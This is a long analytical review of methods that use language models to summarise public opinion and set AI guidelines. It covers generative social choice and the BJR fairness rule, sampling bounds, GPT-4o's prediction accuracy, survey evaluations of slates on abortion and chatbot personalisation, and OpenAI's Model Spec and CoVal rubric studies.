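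Other established rules add up each person's ratings across the slate. Suppose two people can each have a statement they rate 3 and the other rates 0, or they can share two compromise statements that both rate 2. Adding up favours the compromises, because each person's total is 4 rather than 3, while BJR requires the two specific statements. Fish and colleagues prefer BJR's result because they want to know what people think, and adding up tends to produce vague, inoffensive text. That preference seems right for a summary of opinion. BJR is less helpful for writing guidelines, because the statements in a slate can contradict each other. From "Remember everything" and "Remember nothing", a developer learns that users are split, but not what the chatbot should do by default.

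### How many people can the model read at once?

The model needs information about everyone in the group to answer a generative query. Fish and colleagues could fit summaries of 100 people's answers into one prompt, but the summaries from a national consultation would be far too long.

If the model can read only (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people at a time, no procedure can guarantee BJR, however many queries it makes. For 100 people and five statements, that limit is 16 people. Suppose all 100 people like one popular statement, and every set of 16 people also has a niche statement that only they like. When asked about any 16 people, the model can correctly return their niche statement, because it suits them as well as the popular one. Five niche statements satisfy at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 who would all have preferred the popular statement.

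A model that can read 20 people at a time could find the right statement if the procedure tried every group of 20, but 100 people form about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. Larger prompts don't remove the problem. Even if the model reads an eighth of the participants at once, the number of queries needed in the worst case is at least

(2/k) × e^(n / 12k)

For 10,000 people and ten statements, this comes to about 3 × 10³⁵.

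These results depend on an unrealistic case in which every set of people, however arbitrary, has a statement that only they like. Real opinions have more structure. If opinions run from left to right and people like statements close to their own position, a statement that pleases both ends will also please the middle. The VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory, measures this structure. It is the size of the largest group of people in which every subset has a statement that exactly those members of the group rate above some level. On a left-right line it is 2, because with three people no statement can pick out only the outer two. If opinions vary in three dimensions, say social, economic and religious, it is 4.

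When the VC dimension d is finite, the procedure can show the model a random sample of participants in each round and still satisfy BJR with high probability. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of participants, so Fish and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to a national audience. In principle it can, but the samples in their proof are very large:

sample size = 16 × C × k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ))

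where δ is the accepted chance of failure and C is a constant that they leave unspecified. With five statements, three-dimensional opinions, a 5% chance of failure and C as low as 1, the formula gives about 86,000 people per query. Much smaller samples may well work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them. For a survey of 100 people, or even 10,000, the proven version has the model read everyone.

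### How well did a real model answer?

The revised version of the paper tests GPT-4o on data from the abortion study. For the discriminative query, the researchers gave the model a participant's written answers and ratings of four example statements, and had it predict the participant's rating of a fifth. The 500 predictions, five for each of 100 participants, were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

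The procedure uses only the order of the ratings, so it matters more whether the model can predict which of two ratings is higher. GPT-4o did so for 86.7% of the pairs whose true ratings differed, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement and 87.4% when both came from the same person, so it was picking up which people like which statements, and not only which statements are popular or which people give high ratings.

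This is a good result on a fairly easy test. Two of the five example statements were pro-choice, and people's ratings of them had a correlation of 0.88. When the model predicted a person's rating of one, its prompt usually included their rating of the other.

The generative query was harder. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to answer it directly, the statements hardly changed with r, and the model had trouble identifying which participants might agree. So they used a clustering algorithm to find people with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster, and used the discriminative query to pick the best one.

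To test the writing step, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared GPT-4o's statement for each group with the four its members had written. They scored each statement by the predicted rating of the least satisfied member. GPT-4o's statement beat all four in 61.1% of groups. It would have done so in 20% if it were only as good as the members' statements. When the researchers used the best of four GPT-4o attempts, it won in 79.0% of groups.

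All the ratings in this test are predictions, and beating four amateurs' statements falls far short of finding the best possible statement, which nobody can compute. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that the method "assumes that the response truly maximizes the objective". This is a little unfair, since Fish and colleagues generate several candidates and compare them. But the proof requires that no better statement exist, and they can't know how much better an unwritten one would have done.

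For high-stakes uses, they suggest a safeguard called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the finished slate together with statements they had written themselves, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR violation. This would replace predictions with real votes, but the guarantee would cover only the statements on the ballot instead of every possible statement. Hafid and colleagues note that exact methods for enforcing BJR become impractical with tens of thousands of votes, so large consultations would need approximate methods even for this narrower guarantee.

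### What if the answers are only roughly right?

The original proof collapses if the queries contain any errors. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, work out what survives. They describe the errors with four numbers:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
- γ is the share of the best statement's supporters that the generated statement is sure to have.
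- δ is how many rating points lower those supporters may rate it.
- μ reflects the model's habit of writing less than the word limit allows. The model is only sure to compete with statements up to that fraction of the limit.

Perfect answers mean that β and δ are 0 and γ and μ are 1. Otherwise the guarantee weakens in two ways:

extra shortfall allowed in ratings = 2β + δ

group size needed = usual size × 1/(γμ)

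Suppose β and δ are both 1, and γ and μ are both 0.8. The allowed shortfall is then 3 points, and a group that would normally need 20 people needs 32. If 32 people would all rate some statement at 6, the procedure guarantees only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate at 3 or above. The prediction error counts twice because it can make the procedure miss a statement's supporters and can make an assigned statement look better than it is. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid the loss of 2β + δ, and that their group-size requirement is close to the best possible for long slates.

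In this formula, β is the largest error for any person and any statement. GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 can't stand in for it, because individual errors can be much larger than the average. If a single prediction can be off by 3 points, the allowed shortfall is 6 points, which is the whole scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is still useful because it shows that small errors do limited damage, but no one can use it to certify a slate without an upper bound on the model's error.

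In simulations with 60 artificial people, slates did much better than these worst-case limits, but violations of the exact rule increased quickly as queries became less accurate. The more thorough version of the procedure produced no violations in 100 runs with perfect queries. It violated the rule in 45 runs when β and δ were 1 and γ and μ were 0.85, and in all 100 when β and δ were 2 and γ and μ were 0.7.

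The follow-up also limits the slate's total length instead of fixing the number of statements, so the procedure can choose a few long statements or many short ones. Each person in effect controls an equal share of the words. With 80 people and 160 words, each person has two words, and a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. If 90% of people hold a view, statements expressing it should fill 90% of the text.

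Boehmer and colleagues built a version of this with GPT-4o and ran it on three sets of drug reviews and on a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The ratings of the slates came from a separate, more elaborate GPT-4o prompt, not from people, and had a fairly low correlation with the scores used to build the slates. For each slate, the researchers checked 100 other generated statements to see whether a large enough group could have claimed one. Between 5% and 19% of these statements revealed a violation, compared with 13% to 68% for slates made by simpler methods. The procedure clearly helped, but a single violation is enough to fail the rule, so by this measure all four slates failed it, at least under the assignments the procedure had made.

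### Whom does the guarantee cover?

BJR covers only the people whose opinions enter the process, and it compares their slate with every possible statement. The theorem about random samples doesn't extend the guarantee to anyone else, because the procedure draws those samples from the participants to keep the prompts short. It still predicts ratings for every participant.

A small survey can easily undercount a group that is large enough in the population to deserve a statement. Suppose exactly 20% of the public share a view and the slate has five statements, so the group deserves one. A random sample of 100 people will include fewer than 20 members of the group about 46% of the time, and BJR then guarantees the group nothing.

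*Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) estimates how large the sample must be when people either approve or don't approve of each candidate on a fixed list of m. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, about k⁴ log m randomly chosen voters are enough to find a slate that satisfies justified representation for the whole population. In some cases, any method needs at least on the order of k³ voters. This lower limit also applies to BJR, but the k⁴ log m result doesn't, because Kehne proves it for a different strengthening of justified representation that doesn't imply BJR. If the rule protected groups slightly larger than 1/(k + 1) of the population, instead of groups of 1/k, no sample size would be enough to guarantee it with high probability.

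A guarantee that allows some slack is easier to extend. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study a system that consults simulated people before answering a contentious question, and ask how to choose a few who represent everyone. Under their rule, which is related to BJR, a group large enough to deserve several of the k places gets that many responses that suit at least one of its members. They warn that the exact rule "need not transfer from the sample to the full population". An approximate version does, with probability 1 − δ, if the sample has

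n = log(2kN/δ) / (2ε²)

people, where N is the population and ε is the extra share of the population a group needs before it has a claim. With ten places and ε at 0.03, a group needs 13% of the population instead of 10%. For 8 billion people and a 5% chance of failure, Kraiczy and colleagues put the sample at roughly 9,000, but their formula gives about 16,000; the lower figure matches an ε of 0.04.

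The guarantee allows more slack in how well the responses suit people. The model places people and responses in a common space and measures disagreement as an angle. If everyone in a group is within 10 degrees of some response, the theorem only ensures responses within 40 degrees of at least one member. The theorem also assumes that preferences fit this geometry and that the system has each sampled person's ideal response, so inaccurate simulations weaken the guarantee further.

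Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, avoid the generative query, calling it "much more complex and much harder to implement" than drawing random statements from a model. They look for one common-ground statement instead of a slate. Under their rule, 30% of the population can block a statement if they all prefer a set of alternatives that makes up more than 70%, plus a small tolerance, of what the model tends to write. The procedure draws random statements and random voters, and each voter strikes out the worst statement remaining. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it is large. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires nearly 11,000 statements, and the first voter would have to find the worst of them. The guarantee also depends on how often the model produces a view, so one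 it rarely writes counts for little.

The mathematical results that apply beyond the participants all assume random sampling from the population. Fish and colleagues recruited their participants from an online panel, and they could not establish conclusively whether their slate satisfied BJR even for the new sample of 100 people who rated it. The evidence that the slate represents anyone beyond the original participants therefore has to come from those 100 people's ratings.

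## Did a new sample feel represented by the generated statements?

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues used their procedure to condense 100 people's opinions on abortion into five statements, then asked 100 new people to rate them. The new respondents rated the statements highly, but they rated a set from a single GPT-4o prompt almost as highly. Much of both scores comes from how the researchers paired people with statements.

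The original participants answered four background questions, such as where their beliefs came from, and summed up their position in three sentences. The new respondents only rated statements and explained their ratings. Fish and colleagues recruited 110 people for each survey. They removed those who made almost no effort or seemed to have used AI, such as one whose response included a notice about reaching the free-plan limit for GPT-4o. From the rest, they chose 100 to match the country's mix of gender and 2020 presidential vote.

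Each new respondent saw ten statements, five from the procedure and five from the comparison prompt. They rated how well each one captured their view on the same seven-point scale as the original participants, where 3 means "well", 5 "excellently" and 6 "exceptionally". The labels are skewed towards praise, since "well" is only the midpoint. But the instructions set a high standard, describing an ideal summary as one that captures all of a person's thoughts and feelings on the subject.

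### The two slates

Three of the procedure's five statements are strongly pro-choice. They call abortion a decision for a woman and her doctor, essential healthcare, and a private matter that society shouldn't judge. Another says abortion should be illegal in most cases because it takes a life. The last is more moderate. It says abortion should not serve as birth control but should be legal when the mother's life is in danger and, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest.

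Three near-duplicates out of five is the right number if about 60% of people hold that view. To check, Fish and colleagues used the original participants' ratings of five example statements and counted each person towards their favourite, splitting ties. The two pro-choice examples had 59.7 people between them, a statement that abortion should be legal only in certain circumstances had 17, and one that it should be illegal had 15. The other 8.3 preferred legal abortion in the first trimester with restrictions afterwards. No statement on the slate takes that position, but eight people are too few to justify one of the five places.

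The comparison slate's five statements are spread more evenly across the range of views. GPT-4o read all 100 participants' survey responses and wrote five beliefs that Americans might hold: that abortion should be legal as a woman's right, legal at all stages, legal up to a point in the pregnancy, illegal with a few exceptions, and illegal in all cases. The prompt asked for statements that as many people as possible would agree with, but not for a slate that reflected how common each view was, so a better prompt might have improved the slate.

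### Dividing people among the statements

Respondents rated individual statements, not whole slates. To score a slate, Fish and colleagues divided the new respondents into five groups of 20, one for each statement, so that people's average rating of their own group's statement was as high as possible. Each person's score for the slate is their rating of their group's statement. The researchers divided the respondents again in the same way for the comparison slate.

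A made-up case with four people and two statements shows the effect. Each statement must go to two people.

| Person | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Pat | 6 | 5 |
| Quinn | 6 | 2 |
| Rosa | 5 | 1 |
| Sam | 1 | 6 |

Three people prefer A, but only two can have it. Moving Pat to B lowers the total score by one point, while moving Quinn or Rosa would lower it by four, so Pat joins Sam. The average score is then (5 + 6 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 5.5, although the average of all eight ratings is only 4.

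The equal groups make the score sensitive to proportions. If a slate gave three places out of five to a view that only 20 people held, about 40 others would be assigned a statement they disliked. But a respondent can love one statement and still think the slate misrepresents the country, and the survey had no question that would reveal this.

### 84 against 78

| | Procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
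| People rating their statement "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Average rating of own statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People rating their statement below "well" | 1 | 3 |

The procedure did slightly better on all three measures. The difference in averages is the same as if 16 of the 100 people had each rated their statement one level higher.

With 100 respondents, the 95% range is about 76% to 90% for the 84% figure and about 69% to 85% for the 78% figure. (These ranges use Wilson's formula, which is more accurate than the usual margin of error for small samples and for percentages near 0 or 100.) We can't tell from the large overlap whether the procedure was better, because the same people rated both slates. Someone who is hard to please will probably give both slates lower scores, and comparing each person's two scores cancels out this shared variation.

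A paired test therefore counts only the people who put exactly one of their two statements in the top two levels. If the slates were equally good, each of these people would be as likely to favour one as the other.

The paper gives totals, not the number of people in each of these groups. From the totals, the group satisfied only by the procedure's slate must outnumber the group satisfied only by the prompt's slate by six. If the numbers were 6 and 0, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3% of the time. With 7 and 1, it would happen 7% of the time, and with 22 and 16, the largest numbers that fit the totals, about 42%. So the lead passes the conventional 5% threshold only if nobody was satisfied by the prompt's slate alone. That seems unlikely with two slates this different, so the lead is best treated as suggestive.

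### How much of the score comes from the matching?

Someone who rates five varied statements will probably like at least one of them. To see how far this alone could go, suppose that respondents had picked all their ratings at random, with the seven levels equally likely. The chance that all five ratings fall below "excellently" is

(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.19

so 81% of people would have a statement in the top two levels. Their best ratings would average about 5.3, and one or two people in 100 would have nothing rated "well" or above. Forcing people into equal groups would lower these figures only slightly. Random answers would therefore produce almost exactly the results that the procedure's slate achieved.

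The average rating over all ten statements was only 2.74, which shows that respondents weren't simply being generous. That average doesn't rule out random answers, which would average 3, but the ratings also show two patterns that random answers would not. The 20 people matched to the statement against abortion were very critical of all three pro-choice statements, and respondents in every group tended to give those three statements similar ratings.

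Because the three pro-choice statements are similar, respondents had closer to three distinct chances of a good match than five. If each person gave three random ratings, only 64% would have at least one rating in the top two levels, and the average best rating would be 4.7. Groups of fixed size would lower both figures, because one position has to fill 60 places. By this rough standard, 84% is a good result. The slate covered the main positions in about the right proportions, which would not have raised the ratings if people had answered at random.

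In their 2025 follow-up, Boehmer and colleagues measure the effect of matching more directly, although a model did the rating. Their procedure kept the groups it had formed while building each slate. They estimate that regrouping people by the final ratings would typically have raised the average rating by around 15%.

A future survey could avoid the problem by assigning people to statements before they rate anything. New respondents could first write their own three-sentence summary, as the original participants did, and a model or a person could use it to choose their statement. Because the ratings would play no part in that choice, they could test how well the statement represents each respondent.

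### Did any group have a complaint?

Fish and colleagues also used the new ratings to check for violations of BJR, the fairness rule described in the previous section. A violation here would require 20 people who all rated another statement at or above some level and their own assigned statements below it. The largest group that rated statements this way had 5 people for the procedure's slate and 9 for the prompt's slate, so both slates passed.

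For the procedure's slate, the 84% figure had already ruled out most possible violations. Only 16 people rated their own statement below "excellently", fewer than the 20 needed for a shared complaint at that level or any lower one. The check could fail only if 20 people found another statement exceptional and their own no better than excellent. It's reassuring that this didn't happen, but such a complaint would have been rather mild.

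The check also covers only the ten statements in the survey. Suppose 25 of the respondents wanted abortion to be legal but also wanted parents to be told when a minor seeks an abortion. None of the ten statements mentions parents, so none would have fully expressed the view these respondents shared.

The survey did collect material that could reveal such a gap, because respondents had to explain what they would add to each statement for it to represent them fully. Researchers could turn the most common additions into new statements and ask another sample to rate them alongside the slate. That would be a harder test than one where half the statements come from the slate.

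### The earlier survey on chatbots

The first version of the paper used a different topic. In November 2023, as part of OpenAI's grant programme, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and generated five statements from the answers. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their full opinion on a five-level scale. After the same kind of matching, 75 people chose "perfectly" and 18 chose "mostly", for a combined 93% (95% confidence interval about 86% to 97%).

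This is a weaker result than the 84% on abortion. With five levels and five statements, random answers would put 92% of people in the top two levels for at least one statement. The survey had no comparison slate, so it can't show how well a simple prompt would have done. The topic was also much easier. Four of the five statements called for privacy and user control in slightly different words, and the fifth said that chatbots should avoid giving false or misleading information, which almost everyone wants.

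Fish and colleagues conclude that the slate accurately reflects differences of opinion because each group rated its own statement clearly higher than the other four. But they had used those same ratings to form the groups. Any ratings that aren't uniform, even random ones, will show some preference of this kind after matching.

Their reading of the original answers is more convincing. Of the 100 people whose opinions went into the slate, 72 raised privacy, data security or user control, although the introductory material hadn't directed them to these subjects. The repetition therefore plausibly came from the participants and not from GPT-4.

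Seven of the new respondents felt less well represented. Four of them didn't trust companies to respect users' choices or keep data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the privacy risks. Seven people are too few to get a statement of their own, but the format also worked against the second view. Every statement had to name the most important rule for personalisation, which made it hard to represent someone who mainly wants more personalisation.

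The respondents were judging summaries of their own opinions, so the result does not show 93% support for privacy rules, even though the statements look like guidelines. Someone may feel that a statement about user consent captures their view perfectly and still object to a particular consent rule, for instance because it makes the chatbot ask permission every few minutes.

### When a model replaces the respondents

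In the 2025 follow-up, GPT-4o rated the slates because Boehmer and colleagues considered it infeasible to ask the people who had written the drug reviews and consultation comments. It used a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 means a statement covers most of the details of a person's view.

The procedure averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 on the four datasets. A single prompt that included everyone's comments and, unlike the one in the abortion study, asked for a proportional slate averaged between 2.75 and 3.10. The procedure's lead was 16% to 25%, compared with 3% among the human raters of the abortion slates. The topics, scales and versions of the procedure all differ, so the larger lead may be genuine. It may also reflect how GPT-4o scores statements, since its instructions put a lot of weight on how many details a statement covers, and the procedure selects statements partly for their detail.

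The follow-up also tested slates of five statements with no word limit, closer to the original design. These were two to three times as long as the others but still scored lower on average (2.76 to 3.20), because five statements left some people with a very poor match. On reviews of a weight-loss drug, a prompt that contained no reviews scored 3.15, while the prompt that contained them scored 2.75. The full procedure scored 3.39, which was not clearly better than the prompt without reviews (p = 0.053). Apparently GPT-4o could already predict fairly well what people say about weight-loss drugs.

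Boehmer and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with some human votes. They took 51 people from the Bowling Green consultation who had voted both for and against other residents' comments, and sampled five votes of each kind per person. For 84% of these people, GPT-4o's average rating was higher for the comments they had supported than for those they had opposed. This shows that the model can roughly predict what someone likes, but averaging over five votes hides errors on individual comments. Residents wrote these comments, and a model that predicts votes on them may still overrate statements in its own style.

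Chooi and colleagues, who include two researchers from the original paper, likewise tested their method for finding common-ground statements on a synthetic dataset of preferences. The 2023 and 2024 surveys therefore remain the main evidence of how real people respond to the statements these procedures generate.

### Trust, but verify

Fish and colleagues propose a "trust, but verify" safeguard in which participants rate the finished slate alongside their own statements before anyone adopts it. If the ratings reveal a BJR violation, the organisers can run the same procedure again, using participants' real ratings of every statement on the ballot instead of the model's predictions. Picking the best statement from the ballot is simple, and the resulting slate is certain to satisfy BJR with respect to those statements. The model can therefore improve the slate by writing statements that nobody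 else thought of, but its errors can't cause an unfair slate to pass unnoticed unless the statement that would expose it is missing from the ballot.

Participants' own statements may be a weak test of the slate. A person writing about abortion describes their own view, including details few others share, so it may be hard to find 20 people who all rate that statement highly. In the tests in the previous section, GPT-4o's statements usually beat those written by group members. The ballot would be a harder test if it also included statements from a different model, or from campaigners on each side who want to show that the slate ignores them.

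The larger obstacle is the number of ratings needed. With 100 participants, a ballot of everyone's statements plus the slate has 105 entries, so a full set would require 10,500 ratings. If each participant rated ten statements, as the new respondents in the abortion study did, each entry would get about ten ratings. A view supported by 20 participants would then get about two high ratings, which are easy to mistake for chance. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), an overview of mathematical work on voting and deliberation, describes such incomplete ratings as the key technical challenge for online platforms where participants write the statements.

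The first version of the paper suggested going further and replacing each of the model's generative queries with a round of participation. In each round, people and models would both propose statements, and the participants would vote for a winner. A slate of five statements would take five rounds. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that such steps add legitimacy but make the process harder to scale, and scale was one of the main reasons for using a model.

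The original participants can verify only that the slate is fair to them. A consultation meant to speak for the public would still need a new sample of people, who could rate the same ballot.

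## Do new respondents prefer answers written to the public's criteria?

People who use an AI assistant see its answers but rarely read the guidelines behind them. The best evidence on how the public judges those answers comes from two linked OpenAI studies. In the second study, criteria written by one group of people predicted which answers new people would prefer, but only moderately better than chance. Neither study shows that the public prefers answers written to its own criteria, although the second collected the data needed to test this.

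### How well did the Model Spec match people's rankings?

For its 2025 survey, OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. The first answer listed environmental, health and cultural considerations and left the decision to the user. The second defended personal freedom, the third defended beef as part of many countries' heritage, and the fourth told people to stop because cows are intelligent and sentient.

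OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on prompts about honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The choice of answers probably raised agreement. The Spec calls for objectivity, so the balanced answer on beef should rank above the one telling everyone to give it up, and people who dislike being lectured will also prefer the balanced answer. GPT-5 Thinking may also have guessed what people like without relying on the Spec, since, as OpenAI points out, its training included data on human preferences. If the model ranked the answers again without the Spec, the drop in agreement would show how much the Spec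 contributes.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the researcher-led method, a researcher reviewed people's preferences and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported each one. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. One conversation, for example, contained a sign that people would want the assistant to notice indirect hints of suicidal intent. But the researcher-led method becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

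The automated method tests a proposal on the same rankings that inspired it, so some proposals will look good by luck, as some clauses do in a policy dialogue. Tests on new people could have shown which proposals were real improvements, but OpenAI did not take the proposals back even to the original participants. Those participants had also judged each answer in isolation. Someone who wanted the assistant to write erotica, for example, didn't have to weigh that against children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent.

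### From rankings to criteria

A ranking doesn't reveal the reason behind it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot apologizes for not speaking that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it politely asks what the two odd words mean. The person who judged this pair preferred the longer reply because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. An outsider who saw only the ranking might guess that this person liked detail, and a model trained on that guess would learn the wrong lesson.

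OpenAI therefore also had each participant rate six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 after ranking the answers to a prompt. A positive rating meant that a good answer should meet the criterion, and a negative rating meant that it should not. The further the rating was from zero, the more the person cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its author's rating.

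Hitzig and colleagues turned this material into rubrics for 986 prompts, which they published as the CoVal dataset. They first used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side", which left about 15,000 criteria.

The full rubric for a prompt has 15 criteria on average, with ratings from about 17 people, and the criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

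The core rubric is a shorter version meant to avoid conflicts between criteria. Using a language model and some human review, Hitzig and colleagues rephrased every criterion so that meeting it was good, merged overlapping ones, and selected up to four of the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

Removing a conflict means overruling some participants. In the Senegal example, at least one participant wanted the answer to cover only the economic advantages the user asked about, but the core rubric requires it to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core rubrics often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

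### Scoring an answer

On the core rubric, an answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. The full rubric uses a weighted sum over the criteria that the answer meets:

score = Σ (average rating × ⁴√number of raters) / highest possible total

In a made-up case, a prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and the rubric has three criteria. Sixteen people give "cites evidence from real trials" an average rating of 6 and "takes one side" an average of −4. One of them also writes in "explains the history of the idea" and rates it 9. Multiplying each average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, which is 2 for sixteen people and 1 for one person, gives the criteria 12, −8 and 9 points.

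The highest possible total is 21, for an answer that cites trials, explains the history and doesn't take sides. An answer that only cites trials scores 12 / 21, or about 0.57. If it also takes a side, it scores (12 − 8) / 21, or about 0.19.

The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people have rated. In this example, one person's wish for some history counts three-quarters as much as a criterion that sixteen people rated fairly highly. The other fifteen might think the history wastes space, but they never had a chance to rate it.

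### New answers and new people

The follow-up study tested the rubrics on new answers and new people, using 140 of the prompts. To make the new answers, Hitzig and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt's original favourite in two ways. For the first version, the model rewrote the answer up to three times, each time working in another criterion from the full rubric. For the second, it did the same number of rewrites without the rubric, aiming to make the answer more helpful and clear. This second version is a comparison output, needed to tell whether people liked the criteria or just liked a more polished answer.

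Each participant ranked all three versions for up to 20 prompts. The 685 returning participants saw only prompts they had worked on before. The 297 new participants came from 31 countries.

Returning and new participants both preferred the answer with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The full and core rubrics predicted preferences about equally well in both groups. It makes sense that the rubrics weren't much better at predicting the preferences of returning participants, since each person was only one of about 17 who contributed to a typical rubric.

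The rubrics predicted the group as a whole much better. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues averaged the positions people gave the three answers and ordered the answers by their averages. The full rubric's scores matched that order on 75% of pairs, and the core rubric's on 76%. With 140 prompts and three pairs for each, the margin of error is about four points, so the difference between the two rubrics could be due to chance.

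These figures combine new and returning participants, but the new ones may have influenced them more. If the 140 prompts were typical, about 17 people had worked on each in the original study, so returning participants could have supplied at most about 2,300 rankings. The 297 new participants could have supplied nearly 6,000.

The scores also predicted people's choices much more reliably when they were far apart. When two answers had almost the same score, people's choices were close to chance. The rubrics are therefore more useful for spotting a clearly worse answer than for choosing between two similar ones.

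### Why a crowd is easier to predict than a person

A rubric can exactly match a group's overall ranking of answers and still mispredict individuals' preferences 40% of the time. Suppose five people rank three answers about universal basic income. Answer A cites trials, B lists pros and cons, and C argues for one side. The rubric scores A highest and C lowest.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Pairs the rubric gets right |
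|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | A | B | C | 3 of 3 |
| Hana | A | C | B | 2 of 3 |
| Ivo | B | A | C | 2 of 3 |
| Jill | C | A | B | 1 of 3 |
| Kofi | B | C | A | 1 of 3 |

The average positions are 1.8 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.2 for C, so the crowd's order is A, B, C, which matches the rubric's on all three pairs. But the rubric gets only 9 of the 15 individual choices right, and Gus is the only person who ranks the answers exactly as it does. A better rubric wouldn't help, because these people split three to two on each pair, so at least two of them will disagree with whichever answer it ranks higher.

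Disagreement among raters therefore sets a ceiling on accuracy. Hitzig and colleagues measured how often two people who had compared the same pair of answers chose the same one, and plotted this agreement rate next to the rubrics' results. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate. In a crowd that splits 60 to 40 on every pair, two randomly chosen people agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but a rubric that always sides with the majority is right 60% of the time. In general, if two people agree with probability a, then

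best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The two main results also give a rough idea of where the ceiling was in this study. Suppose that on a typical pair a share m of people are on the majority side, and that the rubric picks that side 75% of the time. Its accuracy for individuals is then

0.75m + 0.25(1 − m)

which comes to 62% when m is 0.74. On these assumptions, even a rubric that always sided with the majority would have been right about only 74% of individual choices. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the rubric is likelier to pick the majority's side when the majority is large.

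The rubrics' 60% is better than it looks, and much of the remaining error would persist however much the criteria improved. People in general seem to differ this much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences vary substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models.

Averaging also makes it hard to compare these results with the much higher correlation of 0.841 in the mental-health study by Konya and colleagues. They averaged several experts' ratings of each answer, which removes much of the individual disagreement. Experts in one field probably also disagree less than members of the public from 31 countries.

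### Did people prefer the rubric-based rewrite?

Everyone in the follow-up study ranked the rubric-based rewrite against the general one. Those rankings could have answered this question directly, but Hitzig and colleagues do not report how often respondents ranked the rubric-based rewrite higher.

The 75% match with the crowd's order doesn't show how often the crowd preferred the rubric-based rewrite to the general one. Suppose the rubric's scores always put the rubric-based rewrite first, the general rewrite second and the original last, and the crowd always preferred both rewrites to the original. Two of the three pairs would then match on every prompt, and a 75% match overall would mean that the rubric-based rewrite beat the general one on only a quarter of the prompts. But if all the mismatches involved the original, the rubric-based rewrite could have beaten the general one on every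 prompt. It seems more likely than not to have won on more than half of them, because higher scores generally did predict preferences, but this is a guess.

Another result suggests that the follow-up was a fairly easy test. For the four answers in the original study, the full rubric matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs, and the core rubric on 58%. Predictions usually get worse on new material, but here they got better. Hitzig and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the original answers' scores varied widely and the new ones' scores were closer together. But they also found that small gaps are hard to predict, so the closer scores should have made the follow-up harder.

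A more plausible explanation is that many of the original answers took opposing positions, like the four about beef, whereas the follow-up used three versions of one popular answer. People who disagree about beef can still agree that one version of an answer is clearer or better supported than another. If more people ranked each prompt in the follow-up, that may also have helped, because the crowd's order would depend less on chance.

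If this explanation is right, the rubrics did worst where the answers differed most in values, which is where a developer most needs to know what the public wants.

The 61% also looks low compared with the 80% agreement between participants and GPT-5 Thinking with the Model Spec. Both figures concern the original study, but OpenAI may have calculated its figure differently, so the real gap could be smaller. If most of the gap is real, a capable model's overall judgment predicts people's rankings better than a tally of their own criteria does. People may be better at recognising an answer they like than at describing one in advance. It would then be risky to treat a rubric as a full statement of what people want, even if they wrote it themselves.

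### Predicting a preference is different from winning approval

Even perfectly predicting people's rankings wouldn't show that they approve of the answers. Someone may rank one of three answers first while finding all of them condescending. And because all three answers in the follow-up came from the same original, people who wanted a completely different kind of answer couldn't choose one. Measuring approval requires asking whether each answer is good enough. The original study came closer by letting participants mark answers as unacceptable.

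A high rubric score is even weaker evidence of what new respondents prefer, because it measures how well a model's answers fit the criteria and involves no new ratings from the public. Hitzig and colleagues scored five models from the GPT-5 family, and all of them averaged well above 50%. The "thinking" versions scored higher than the chat versions, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest.

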